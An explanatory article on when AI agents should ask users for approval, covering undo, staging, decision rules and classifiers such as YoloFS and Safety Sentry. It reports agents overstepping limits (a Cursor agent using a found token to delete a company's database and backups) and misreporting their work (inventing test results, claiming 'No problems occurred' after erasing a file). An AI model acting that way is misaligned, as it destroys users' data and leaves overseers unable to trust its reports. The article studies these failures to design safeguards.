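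Full requests take about twice as long to answer as short ones, so a user willing to spend 15 minutes a day on approvals could answer about 55 short requests or 27 full ones. People in this study caught 45% of the unsafe actions with short requests and 76% with the fullest ones. If an agent wants to take 55 actions, sends full requests for 27 chosen at random and lets the rest go ahead, people will catch about 37% of the unsafe actions, which is worse than sending short requests for all 55. People catch more unsafe actions this way only if the 27 include at least 60% of them. An agent that asks less often therefore needs to be reasonably good at choosing when to ask. This calculation leaves out fatigue, which would favour sending fewer requests.

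### What a good request shows

The most useful thing an approval request can show is the action's effect, in words the user would use. For an email, that means the recipient in full and the contents of the attachment. For a command, it means the files that will change. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether the user can reverse the action, since a person may sensibly approve an edit that one click can undo but stop at a permanent deletion.

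An approval request should state the total the user will pay, including delivery and any renewals. When an agent makes several purchases for one task, the request should also give the running total, because five requests for $19.99 look small one at a time, as Amazon's in-app customers found.

Most current approval requests leave out what the agent chose by itself. Users already know what they asked for, so their attention is best spent on what they haven't seen. The examples below, with invented prices and details, show the difference that including the agent's choices could make.

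| Usual request | Request with the missing information |
|---|---|
| Check out 23 items for $164? | Check out 23 items for $164? One was not on your list: 72 eggs (4 cartons of 18), $38. |
| Book the Grand for $180? | Book the Grand for two nights, $360 in total, with no refund after Friday? You asked for somewhere near the station. Two cheaper hotels also matched. |
| Send report.csv to the auditor? | Send report.csv to the auditor? It contains 412 full invoice rows. You asked to send totals only. |

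Approval requests are only as reliable as the facts in them. Software outside the model can supply some of those facts, for example by comparing a typed list with the cart. Deciding whether an attachment breaks an instruction like "totals only" requires more interpretation, and the software may get it wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement in a request to link to the recorded events behind it, and any gaps in the record to be marked. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a confident summary is false.

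A general warning is a poor substitute for specific facts about the request. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were quick to verify. "One item was not on your list" meets both conditions if it appears at the checkout, since the user can confirm it in a second or two. "AI can make mistakes, please review your order" gives the user nothing specific to check.

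Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may object to deleting that folder or to deleting anything. If the only way to refuse is a plain "no", the agent may propose a slightly different deletion, giving the user another request to answer.

For some commands, nobody can state the effect in advance. A command like "python3 setup.py" may do different things on different computers, so an accurate approval request would have to list its effect as unknown. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human oversight provides no real control if the person gets the wrong evidence or gets involved only after the change has taken effect. Staging can avoid both problems for changes to files, because the user sees a list of what the command actually did before deciding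 whether to apply the changes.

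## Undoing an action after it has happened

Undoing an action is the main alternative to asking for approval first. It spares the user a question whenever the assistant is right, but someone has to notice each mistake in time to reverse it, and someone has to pay for the reversal.

### What Amazon could take back

Amazon usually deducts return postage from a refund unless the problem was Amazon's fault. Business Insider's *There's a hidden perk when you use Amazon's Alexa to order items* reports that it made an exception for physical goods ordered through Alexa. Customers paid the postage at first, and Amazon reimbursed them within seven days of the refund.

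This made a wrong order only a nuisance, since the customer had to repack the item and send it back, and Amazon paid for the rest. The Neitzels in Dallas apparently didn't think returning their dollhouse was worth the trouble, since GeekWire reported that they planned to give it to charity.

Digital purchases arrive too quickly to cancel before delivery, but Amazon can reverse them without the customer shipping anything back. According to Amazon's *Cancel an Accidental Purchase*, Amazon refunds customers who cancel an unwanted Prime Video purchase and removes the video from their account. Business Insider reported that customers had seven days to request a refund for music bought through Alexa.

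By the time the couple in Portland learned that Alexa had sent their conversation to an employee, the employee had already listened to it. Deleting the file could not make the employee forget what was in it, and no refund policy could have helped. The conversation was only about floors, but disclosing a medical diagnosis would have been just as irreversible.

### Forms of undo and who pays for them

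A purchase is easiest to reverse before it leaves the warehouse. Amazon's customers had 30 minutes to cancel a 1-Click order, according to Tom's Guide. With Amazon's newer Auto Buy feature, a Prime member sets a target price and ticks a box, and the software checks the price every 30 minutes and places the order automatically when the target is met. When Modern Retail tested the feature in late 2025 for *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the small print gave users 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. Amazon (2026) still lists the feature under Alexa for Shopping, the new name for Rufus.

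Gmail's "Undo Send" works by delaying each message, because nobody can cancel an email that has already arrived. Google (2009) introduced the feature, with a five-second delay, after an employee emailed the wrong person. Users can now extend the delay to 30 seconds, according to *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023).

A five-second delay before an email goes out is often enough for someone who has just pressed "send" and sees the wrong name at the top. The same delay is nearly useless when an agent sends the email, because the user is probably doing something else. An agent's delay has to last until the user is likely to check the email, which could be hours.

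Deletions can usually wait that long, because few people need data to disappear immediately. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database and all backups of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explained that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer, and that Railway's system had handled its deletion request like any other.

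Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data, but later restored it. The company then broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. A business notices within minutes that its database has gone, so two days should be plenty of time to reverse the deletion.

Restoring an earlier version requires a saved copy, and whoever keeps the copies pays to store them. Some actions have no earlier version to restore, so software can at best take a second action that offsets the first, which database engineers call compensation. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step of an agent's plan and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. For example, an agent that has booked a hotel and then can't get a flight would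 cancel the hotel, and the traveller would lose at most a cancellation fee.

That fee can be large. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive, even when it is technically possible. Few agents can compensate for anything yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it looked for, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

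Staging leaves much less to reverse because the action hasn't taken full effect. Alexa for Shopping offers staging as well as Auto Buy. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), its Scheduled Actions can put items in a cart for the customer to review before checkout. Nothing in the cart is bought until the customer checks out, while an Auto Buy order arrives even if the customer ignores the notice.

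| Form of undo | How long the chance lasts | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling before dispatch | 30 minutes for a 1-Click order, 24 hours for Auto Buy | The seller, but very little |
| Free return | Until the seller's return period ends | The seller pays the postage, and the customer spends the time |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail, 48 hours at Railway | Everyone who wanted the action done at once |
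| Restoring an earlier version | As long as somebody keeps a copy | Whoever stores the copies |
| Staging | Until the user accepts the changes | The user, who has to review them |

### Somebody has to notice

An Auto Buy request can stay active for six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*. Amazon notifies the customer when it places the order, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel. Modern Retail gives the example of someone who put garden tools on watch months ago and no longer wants them. If that customer overlooks the notification among a dozen delivery updates, they can no longer cancel and have to return the tools, which is more trouble.

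A receipt works as a safeguard only if it reaches the person who pays while the order can still be cancelled, and has enough detail to show what is wrong. Several parents whose children ordered toys by voice found out after the goods had shipped. Even if it had arrived in time, a message reading "Your order is confirmed" would not have helped them much. A more useful message would have been "Dollhouse, $170, ordered by voice at 7:40 p.m., cancel by 8:10."

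An activity log helps people work out what happened, but they have to suspect something before they open it. The log also doesn't reverse the action. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes this point about Google's system for agent payments. The system's records can show what information each party to a disputed purchase received, but the article's headline calls the system "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

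Damage to files can be harder to spot than an unwanted parcel. Among the coding agent incidents Zhong and colleagues collected in which the reports made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed harm must be higher, because users can't report what they haven't seen.

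The agents often failed to report what had gone wrong. In 68% of cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% they gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Notifications should therefore come from software that records the actual changes or payments, not from the agent's summary of its work.

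### The case for undo over warnings

Designers argued for undo long before AI agents existed. Jef Raskin, who created Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface*, which Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) summarises, that computers should carry out commands and let people reverse them. People who see "Are you sure?" many times a day learn to click "OK" without thinking, so the question slows them down without stopping the rare mistake.

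A Salon writer lost the minutes of a board meeting by mistakenly confirming a deletion. Someone had asked for a copy, and the writer meant to choose "Beam Memo" on a Palm Pilot, an early handheld computer, but hit "Delete Memo". The writer expected a question about beaming, so misread the confirmation box and clicked "OK".

Raskin thought that making a confirmation harder to answer by habit would fail too, because an unusual confirmation step draws attention to itself and the user may forget to reconsider the original decision. He explains this in his corrections on the publisher's site, InformIT, since a misprint in the book had him saying nearly the opposite.

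Aza Raskin, Jef's son, stated his rule in the title of a 2007 *A List Apart* article, *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo*. His example of a warning came from the game *Guild Wars*, where players who wanted to delete a character had to type its name, which made them concentrate on typing. His model for undo was Gmail, which deleted a message without asking, showed an "Undo" link, and kept the message in the trash in case the user missed the link.

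RoomLine's callers and Hossain's best-informed reviewers caught most of the mistakes they were explicitly asked about, so Platt took this argument too far in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* by calling confirmation "completely ineffective". Platt and the Raskins were writing about vague questions that appeared constantly and were almost always unnecessary. Their prediction fits the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code much better than it fits someone who gets one specific question a week.

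Their examples also mostly concern a person's own work on a system that can keep a copy. Aza Raskin's readers pointed out that in a shared document, somebody else may already have typed where the deleted paragraph used to be. They also noted that delaying every email so that it can be unsent would annoy people with urgent business, and that a person who deletes something private may want it gone immediately, while an undo requires keeping it for at least a few minutes.

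Undo is also harder to build than a warning because, as Salon noted, the program has to record every change to the user's data. The Palm Pilot could undo an edit to a memo but not the deletion of a whole memo, which was when its owner most needed undo.

### How often people recovered from agents' mistakes

Zhong and colleagues studied the outcomes of 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks involving coding agents. Where they could tell how recoverable the harm was, 40% was unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to repair. The unrecoverable 40% included 23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss, such as work done since the last saved version.

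These figures probably make agents' mistakes look more permanent than they usually are. Someone who gets a file back in ten seconds has little reason to complain publicly. A person may also report data as lost when it isn't, as PocketOS's founder did in the days before Railway restored the database. Even so, programmers have better undo tools than most people, and in these reports they often couldn't use them.

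The main tool is Git, which keeps a history of a project's files. It covers only the files the user has chosen to track, and 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project. Git also stores the history in an ordinary folder, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history too.

Restoring a complete copy can cause new damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways to remove only an agent's edit from a file that someone else had edited afterwards. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work every time. Comparing and merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged, and a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

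In a more worrying database test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo this returned the database to exactly its earlier state, so a simple check would have passed, but the new row was lost. Undo therefore becomes riskier the longer people wait to use it, at least for anything they share.

### How YoloFS stages an agent's work

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer of software between a coding agent and the real files, to make undo the main safeguard when the agent changes them. Every command the agent runs has to go through this layer.

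Suppose an agent compiles a program that includes a downloaded component somebody has tampered with. A hidden script tries to read the user's SSH key, a secret file for logging in to other computers. It also alters a settings file that controls the user's command line. An ordinary approval prompt would show only "cargo build", a routine command for compiling software.

With YoloFS, the agent runs the command without asking. When the script tries to read the key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file, because reading a secret can't be undone. The user refuses, and can make the refusal a permanent rule that stops any command from reading that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS blocks the access.

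The settings file is normally in the user's home directory, where YoloFS asks about access by default, so it may ask the user about that file too. It doesn't ask about changes inside the project. In both cases, YoloFS stages any change that goes ahead by saving the altered version separately and keeping a map of which version the agent should see. The agent then works as if the file had changed, while the real file stays as it was.

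After the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot by marking the current point in a running journal of changes. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, along with the blocked attempt to read the key. The agent can recognise the attack, go back to the previous snapshot and try a different component. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened.

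At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't apply its own changes or answer its own permission questions.

### What the tests of YoloFS found

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would use these tools well by giving Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program for tidying up code also deleted documentation. The agent had no instructions to look for damage, but in 8 of the 11 tasks it noticed the damage in the list of changes and restored the earlier snapshot. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the remaining one.

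In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes but took them for part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held the deletion so the user could reject it.

We don't know whether a user would have rejected it, because an automated program stood in for the user. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. After a real session with hundreds of changed files, a tired person might accept the whole list, much as Matt Smith apparently checked out with 72 eggs in his cart.

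On the team's 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's average from 0.9 user interactions per task to 0.4, and the agent still completed about 99% of the tasks. Codex needed equally few interactions without YoloFS because it changes project files freely and asks only when a command has to run outside its restricted area.

These averages count permission questions but not the final review. A user who reviewed the changes after every task would have about 1.4 interactions per task, more than with Claude Code alone. Reviewing once every ten tasks would reduce this to 0.5. YoloFS therefore reduces interruptions only if each review covers more than two tasks, but a longer list of changes is harder to check carefully.

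YoloFS can stage only changes to files. It can't undo an email or a payment once the agent has sent it, because the effects are on somebody else's computer. An email program could stage the agent's messages as drafts, and an online shop could stage its purchases in a cart, but each service would have to build its own version.

### How far common actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, the mildest being actions with no effect. An action is restorable if there is a full record of the earlier state, the user or agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. It is compensable if a further step can reach an acceptable result at a limited, known cost. It is hard to recover if recovery takes another person's help or unlimited effort, and irreversible if nothing can recall or make up for it. A message delivered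 to an outsider is irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may have read it.

The boundaries between classes are debatable. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with AI assistance, agreed with 75, and rated the action as harder to undo in 67 of the others. The same action can also belong in different classes on different computers. In the pair's browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

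For the things people commonly ask agents to do, the classes work out roughly as follows.

| Action | How far it can be undone | What helps | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Compensable in most cases | Cancelling before dispatch, then returning the goods | The customer's time, any postage the seller won't pay, and anything already eaten or used |
| Booking | Compensable while the terms allow cancellation | Cancelling before the deadline | The cancellation fee, or the full price after the deadline |
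| Deletion | Restorable with a complete copy the user can reach, hard to recover if only the hosting company has one, irreversible if nobody does | Delayed deletion, backups and staging | Work done since the last copy |
| Message | Irreversible once delivered | Saving it as a draft or delaying it, and sending a correction afterwards | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |
| Disclosure of private data | Irreversible | Blocking access beforehand, and replacing a leaked password quickly | The secrecy of the information, and anything a thief has already done with it |

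## Calculating when an agent should ask

The harm a mistake does depends largely on how fully someone can undo the action. To decide whether an agent should ask before acting, a designer can weigh the likelihood and harm of a mistake against the trouble of answering, using a method that predates smart speakers.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this calculation to LookOut, an experimental Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want their calendar. It then either opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted this, or did nothing.

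Horvitz gives each response two values on a scale from 0 to 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they don't. The values in this example are invented.

| Response | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants the calendar. Opening it is worth 1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) on average, which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.8p. Similarly, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2p and doing nothing is worth 0.8 − 0.4p. LookOut should choose the option with the highest value. With these values, it should do nothing when p is below one-third, ask when p is between one-third and two-thirds, and open the calendar when p is above two-thirds.

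The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, so that an unwanted calendar window is worth 0, LookOut should open one only when the probability that the user wants it is at least 75%. Asking is also worthwhile only if it is little trouble for the user. If it were worth just 0.1 less in both columns, it would never beat both alternatives.

LookOut's wrong guesses did little harm. The user could close an unwanted window, and when a message didn't make the day clear, the program showed the whole week instead of guessing. If the user ignored its question, it waited a while and then gave up.

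Doing nothing would probably have been the best response in Portland too, because each time the assistant asked a question, it could mistake the couple's conversation for an answer.

### A simple rule for approval requests

Once a user has given an agent a task, doing nothing is rarely helpful, so the agent mainly chooses between acting and asking. If its next action is wrong with probability e, and a wrong action causes a loss of L after any refund or other reversal, then acting without asking causes an average loss of e × L.

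If the agent asks, answering costs the user c, and the user rejects a share q of the wrong actions, which is the catch rate. The rest still go ahead, at an average cost of e × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when c + e × (1 − q) × L is less than e × L, which simplifies to:

e × q × L > c

For example, suppose a shopping agent chooses the wrong product 5% of the time, and the customer loses $40 on each wrong order because the shop takes no returns. Answering the agent's question takes the customer 30 seconds, which costs $0.25 if their time is worth $30 an hour.

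| Loss from a wrong order | Catch rate | Average saving from asking | Worth $0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 100% | $2.00 | Yes |
| $40 | 13.6% | $0.27 | Barely |
| $40 | 5% | $0.10 | No |
| $4 | 100% | $0.20 | No |

The two low catch rates are only illustrative here, because they come from Anthropic's testers reviewing a coding agent's commands. The wrong toothpaste should be easier for a shopper to spot than a dangerous command was for those testers.

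In the last row, free returns cut the customer's loss to $4, mostly the time it takes to repack the item. Even a customer who caught every mistake would then save less than the questions cost. But the seller still has to cover the postage. If each return costs the seller $8, the seller and customer together lose $12 on a wrong order, and catching every mistake saves them $0.60. The seller may therefore want the agent to ask even when the customer would rather it didn't.

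Under the rule, the lowest catch rate at which asking is worthwhile is c divided by e × L, or 12.5% for the $40 order. If customers caught 90% of mistakes, as RoomLine's callers did when it asked them explicitly, asking would be worthwhile for any loss above about $5.60. Making a question easier to judge can therefore make it worth asking in many more cases.

This simple version assumes that users never reject a correct action. In practice they do, and they lose at least the time needed to place the order again. If users reject a share r of correct actions and each mistaken rejection costs B, asking is worthwhile only if it saves more than c + (1 − e) × r × B.

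Hossain's volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests and rejected 8% of safe ones when they saw short descriptions. With the fullest descriptions, they caught 76% and rejected 14%, but took twice as long to answer. If a mistaken rejection costs $1 and time is again worth $30 an hour, asking with the short description saves a net $0.69 on the $40 order, and asking with the fullest one saves $1.10. The fullest description is better than the short one for losses above about $13, and neither is worth using when the loss is $4.

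The rule also leaves out approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, a question about the $40 order would be worth $0.34 early in the session but $0.10 after 50 prompts. An agent with many possible questions should therefore rank them by e × L and ask only those near the top.

### When nobody answers

An approval request can fail because the user approves a mistake or never answers. The simple rule covers only the first case. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) includes the second in a similar rule for voice agents.

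The calculation starts by assuming that asking always leads to the correct action. If a correct action gains G, a wrong one loses C and a question loses k, the agent should act without asking only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − k / (G + C). With G = 1 and k = 0.3, the threshold is 85% for a reversible action with C = 1 and 97% for an irreversible one with C = 10. This is the simple rule with a perfect catch rate, except that the loss from a wrong action includes the missed benefit of the right one.

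Suppose only 80% of questions get a useful answer, and the agent does nothing after the others. If doing nothing causes no further loss, the thresholds fall to 75% and 95%. Asking is therefore still worthwhile before a high-stakes action, even when a useful answer isn't guaranteed, because the agent won't act without one. This protection is lost if the user carelessly says "yes" or the agent takes silence as consent. Treating a timeout as a refusal, as YoloFS does, is much safer.

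A voice agent is right to act only if the words were meant for it, the speaker was entitled to give the command, and the software understood it correctly. The first condition failed in San Diego, the second in Dallas, and the first and third in Portland. If an agent is 95% sure of each condition, and the three are independent, it is only 86% sure of all of them. That is just enough for the reversible action but well short of the 97% needed for the irreversible one. A near-perfect transcript raises only the third probability, so it doesn't solve the problem.

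Latif and colleagues tested a separate decision layer that uses this kind of evidence on recorded speech. The layer reduced the share of side conversations the agent acted on from 41% to 7–10%. The agent still served 83–85% of genuine requests, assuming users answered its questions successfully. Failing on about one genuine request in six would infuriate people setting a kitchen timer, but might be acceptable for payments.

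### Finding the agent's error rate

The agent's error rate is probably the hardest number to get. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, found that having the model state its own confidence worked badly.

In the simulation, a robot arm has failed at a task, perhaps by dropping an object, and has to diagnose the cause before trying again. The penalty is 1 unit for a correct repair, 10 more for a wrong one, and 3 for asking a person. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15%, and a wrong one 5%.

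| Chance that the robot's diagnosis is right | Average cost of acting | Average cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The two penalties are equal when the robot has about a 59% chance of being right, so it should ask when its chance is lower. If the penalty for asking is 1, the threshold rises to 82%. If it is 6, the threshold drops to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

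The AI models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this pattern. They asked at the same rate even when the penalty for asking changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Some models almost stopped choosing the "cannot be determined" option when it came first in the list instead of last.

The six models tested were fairly small open models, so the result may not apply to the strongest current ones. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on accuracy measured in advance. A shop could measure this accuracy by comparing a sample of its agent's orders with what customers wanted, separately for each type of product.

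### Choosing when to check a long task

The rules so far cover one action at a time. In a longer task, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so a designer also has to decide how many steps the agent should take between checks.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) begins with observations of eight people supervising commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better. One participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

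The participants mostly dealt with mistakes in the same four stages.

1. **Confirm.** The user compares the result so far with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If something is wrong, the user goes through the agent's steps in order until they find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from the wrong step onwards.

Each extra check adds a confirmation, while a long gap between checks makes diagnosis and redoing slower. To balance the two, Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time for every possible position of the next check. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then:

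T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

Here V(j) is the lowest expected time to finish from step j if the later checks are chosen as well as possible. If the first error is at step m, only the steps before it are known to be right, so the calculation continues from m − 1. Each value depends on the values for later steps, so the program starts with the last step and works backwards.

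The example has five steps, which succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. All five succeed in about 32% of attempts (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85), so a user who waits until the end to check will find something wrong about two times in three.

In the published schedule, a user who has verified step 1 then checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Applying the formula to the same numbers suggests that fewer checks would work slightly better.

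| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 |
| After every step | 9.0 |
| After steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 8.3 |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |

These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step and the time spent explaining corrections, neither of which affects the choice. Both of the better schedules check the two weak steps early and let the last two run together.

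The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step task, the model puts a check after nearly every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, and only one check, at the end, if each succeeds 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimated success rates as the agent works. If an agent starts with a record of nine successes in ten attempts and then fails three of the next five, its estimated success rate would drop from 90% to 73%, and the program would schedule more checks.

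### The trial with 48 people

In a trial with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Each person supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. They also made each confirmation 38% quicker on average, because people had less to review.

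The trial conditions favoured intermediate checks because every task in the comparison contained an error. Each participant also did one task without an error, but only so that they wouldn't expect an error every time. When the agent makes no mistakes, extra checks only add time, so if an agent failed in one task out of ten, the checks would save its users far less than 13.54%, and might slow them down.

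The tasks also had clear right answers, and in the model, a user who checks always finds any mistake. But in the earlier study with commercial agents, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts, partly because it was hard to say what counted as wrong. For example, one agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would have preferred.

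A more serious limitation is that the model measures mistakes only by the time they take to fix. Sending a corrected email takes a few seconds, so a wrong one counts as a small mistake, even if it gave a stranger someone's medical history. The model could therefore schedule the check just after the email goes out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

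The two methods can work together. For the $100 birthday party, the agent could ask once after settling the date and the number of guests, because a mistake there would spoil all the later steps. It could then ask again before paying and before emailing the other parents, because those actions are hard to undo.

### When the agent should refuse

Asking gives poor protection against an action that is almost certainly wrong. Suppose an action is 90% likely to be wrong and would cost the user $40 if it were. If users catch 13.6% of mistakes when asked, asking still leaves an average loss of about $31. Refusing avoids that loss and has only a 10% chance of blocking something useful.

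Fixed rules are the simplest way to add refusal. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls one common arrangement an "Approval Gate". Software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules need no probabilities, and users can learn what to expect. But a rule about deleting files would treat a temporary file and somebody's thesis the same way.

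A calculation that assigns penalties to outcomes can choose between acting, asking and refusing, as *CATWAY* (2026) does for robots. Suppose a command is either clearly fine or one of the worst kind, which the robot should refuse, and the robot is unsure which. With the paper's penalties, it should carry out the command if the chance that it is the worst kind is below about 5%, refuse if the chance is above 60%, and ask in between. The range for acting is narrow because the penalty for carrying out one of the worst commands is far larger than the penalty for an unnecessary question.

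In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small AI model to decide whether an agent should act, ask the user or refuse. Before each action, the model reads the user's task, the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and any notes about the user's preferences. For example, it should allow a simple search, ask about a payment with no amount, and refuse to send internal data to an unauthorised outsider.

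The team collected 9,203 examples, about half from agents using real business software filled with invented data and the rest from public tests. Two AI models labelled each example. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They compared Safety Sentry with general-purpose models that had instructions but no special training.

| Result | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
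|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91% | 73% | 70% |
| Asked when it should have acted | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| Acted when it should have asked | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| Correct decisions on an unfamiliar email service | 85% | 81% | 76% |

Safety Sentry therefore asked for confirmation in at most 95% of the cases that needed it (its confirmation recall). The share may have been lower, since Safety Sentry could also have refused some of those actions.

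The last row is the fairest comparison, because the training had covered the other services and taught Safety Sentry how the researchers label cases. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 percentage points to less than 5. Safety Sentry also asked for approval before 16% of the actions it should have run without asking. The email test had only 198 examples, so these figures are rough.

Even a 5% rate of unnecessary questions could be a nuisance, because actions that call for a question are surely far rarer in ordinary work than in the main test, where they made up about a third of cases. If 30 of an agent's 1,000 actions needed a question and the rest were harmless, Safety Sentry would ask about roughly 49 of the harmless actions and at most 29 of the others, so more than 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. At the rates from the email test, about 85% would be unnecessary.

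Chen and colleagues let operators adjust how sure Safety Sentry must be before it acts without asking. Their balanced setting is 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer support system. They chose these settings to minimise the sum of the error rates for missed and unnecessary questions, which treats the two errors as equally bad. In the $40 example with a perfect checker, a missed question costs an average of $1.75 and an unnecessary one costs $0.25. An operator with similar costs should choose a more cautious setting.

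The right decision can also depend on the user. In one test, a note about the user's preferences changed the correct answer, for instance because the user had already approved a type of routine work. Safety Sentry's accuracy fell from 88% to 87%, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72% to 57%. In a separate test with outdated or contradictory notes, Safety Sentry was 81% accurate. An agent that relies on old preferences should therefore give users an easy way to correct them.

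### Asking what the user wants and asking permission

Safety Sentry uses the same "ask" decision whether the agent doesn't know what the user wants or knows but hasn't been given permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates these two problems in a set of 156 test scenarios. An agent asks for clarification with a question like "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" and for permission with one like "May I permanently delete this file?" It may need to ask for permission even when it knows exactly which file the user means.

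*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. An answer has value only if it changes what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options are. Clarification changes the agent's beliefs, while permission, which only a verified act of consent can grant, changes what it may do.

An agent can therefore be highly confident about what a speaker wants and still need permission. Even if Alexa had been certain that Brooke Neitzel wanted a dollhouse in the Dallas case, her parents still wouldn't have agreed to pay for it. If e measures only the chance of misunderstanding the speaker, the simple rule gives no reason to ask in that case. The rule works better if "wrong" includes anything that the person with authority hasn't approved. The agent can ask the child to clarify what she wants, but it has to ask a parent for permission.

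An agent can often find a missing fact without asking anyone, for instance by looking up an address in old emails, but it can't get permission the same way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long an agent should keep searching before it asks a busy person. In its example, the agent should ask immediately if the burden of asking is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

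People also disagree about when an agent needs permission. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios in DelegationBench, and all three agreed on only 79. Their votes were 81% for going ahead when the user had directly requested the action, and 53% when the user had asked for something narrower, such as a review of the calendar rather than a change to it. Three students can't represent users in general, but their disagreement is a reason to let people choose how much an agent may assume.

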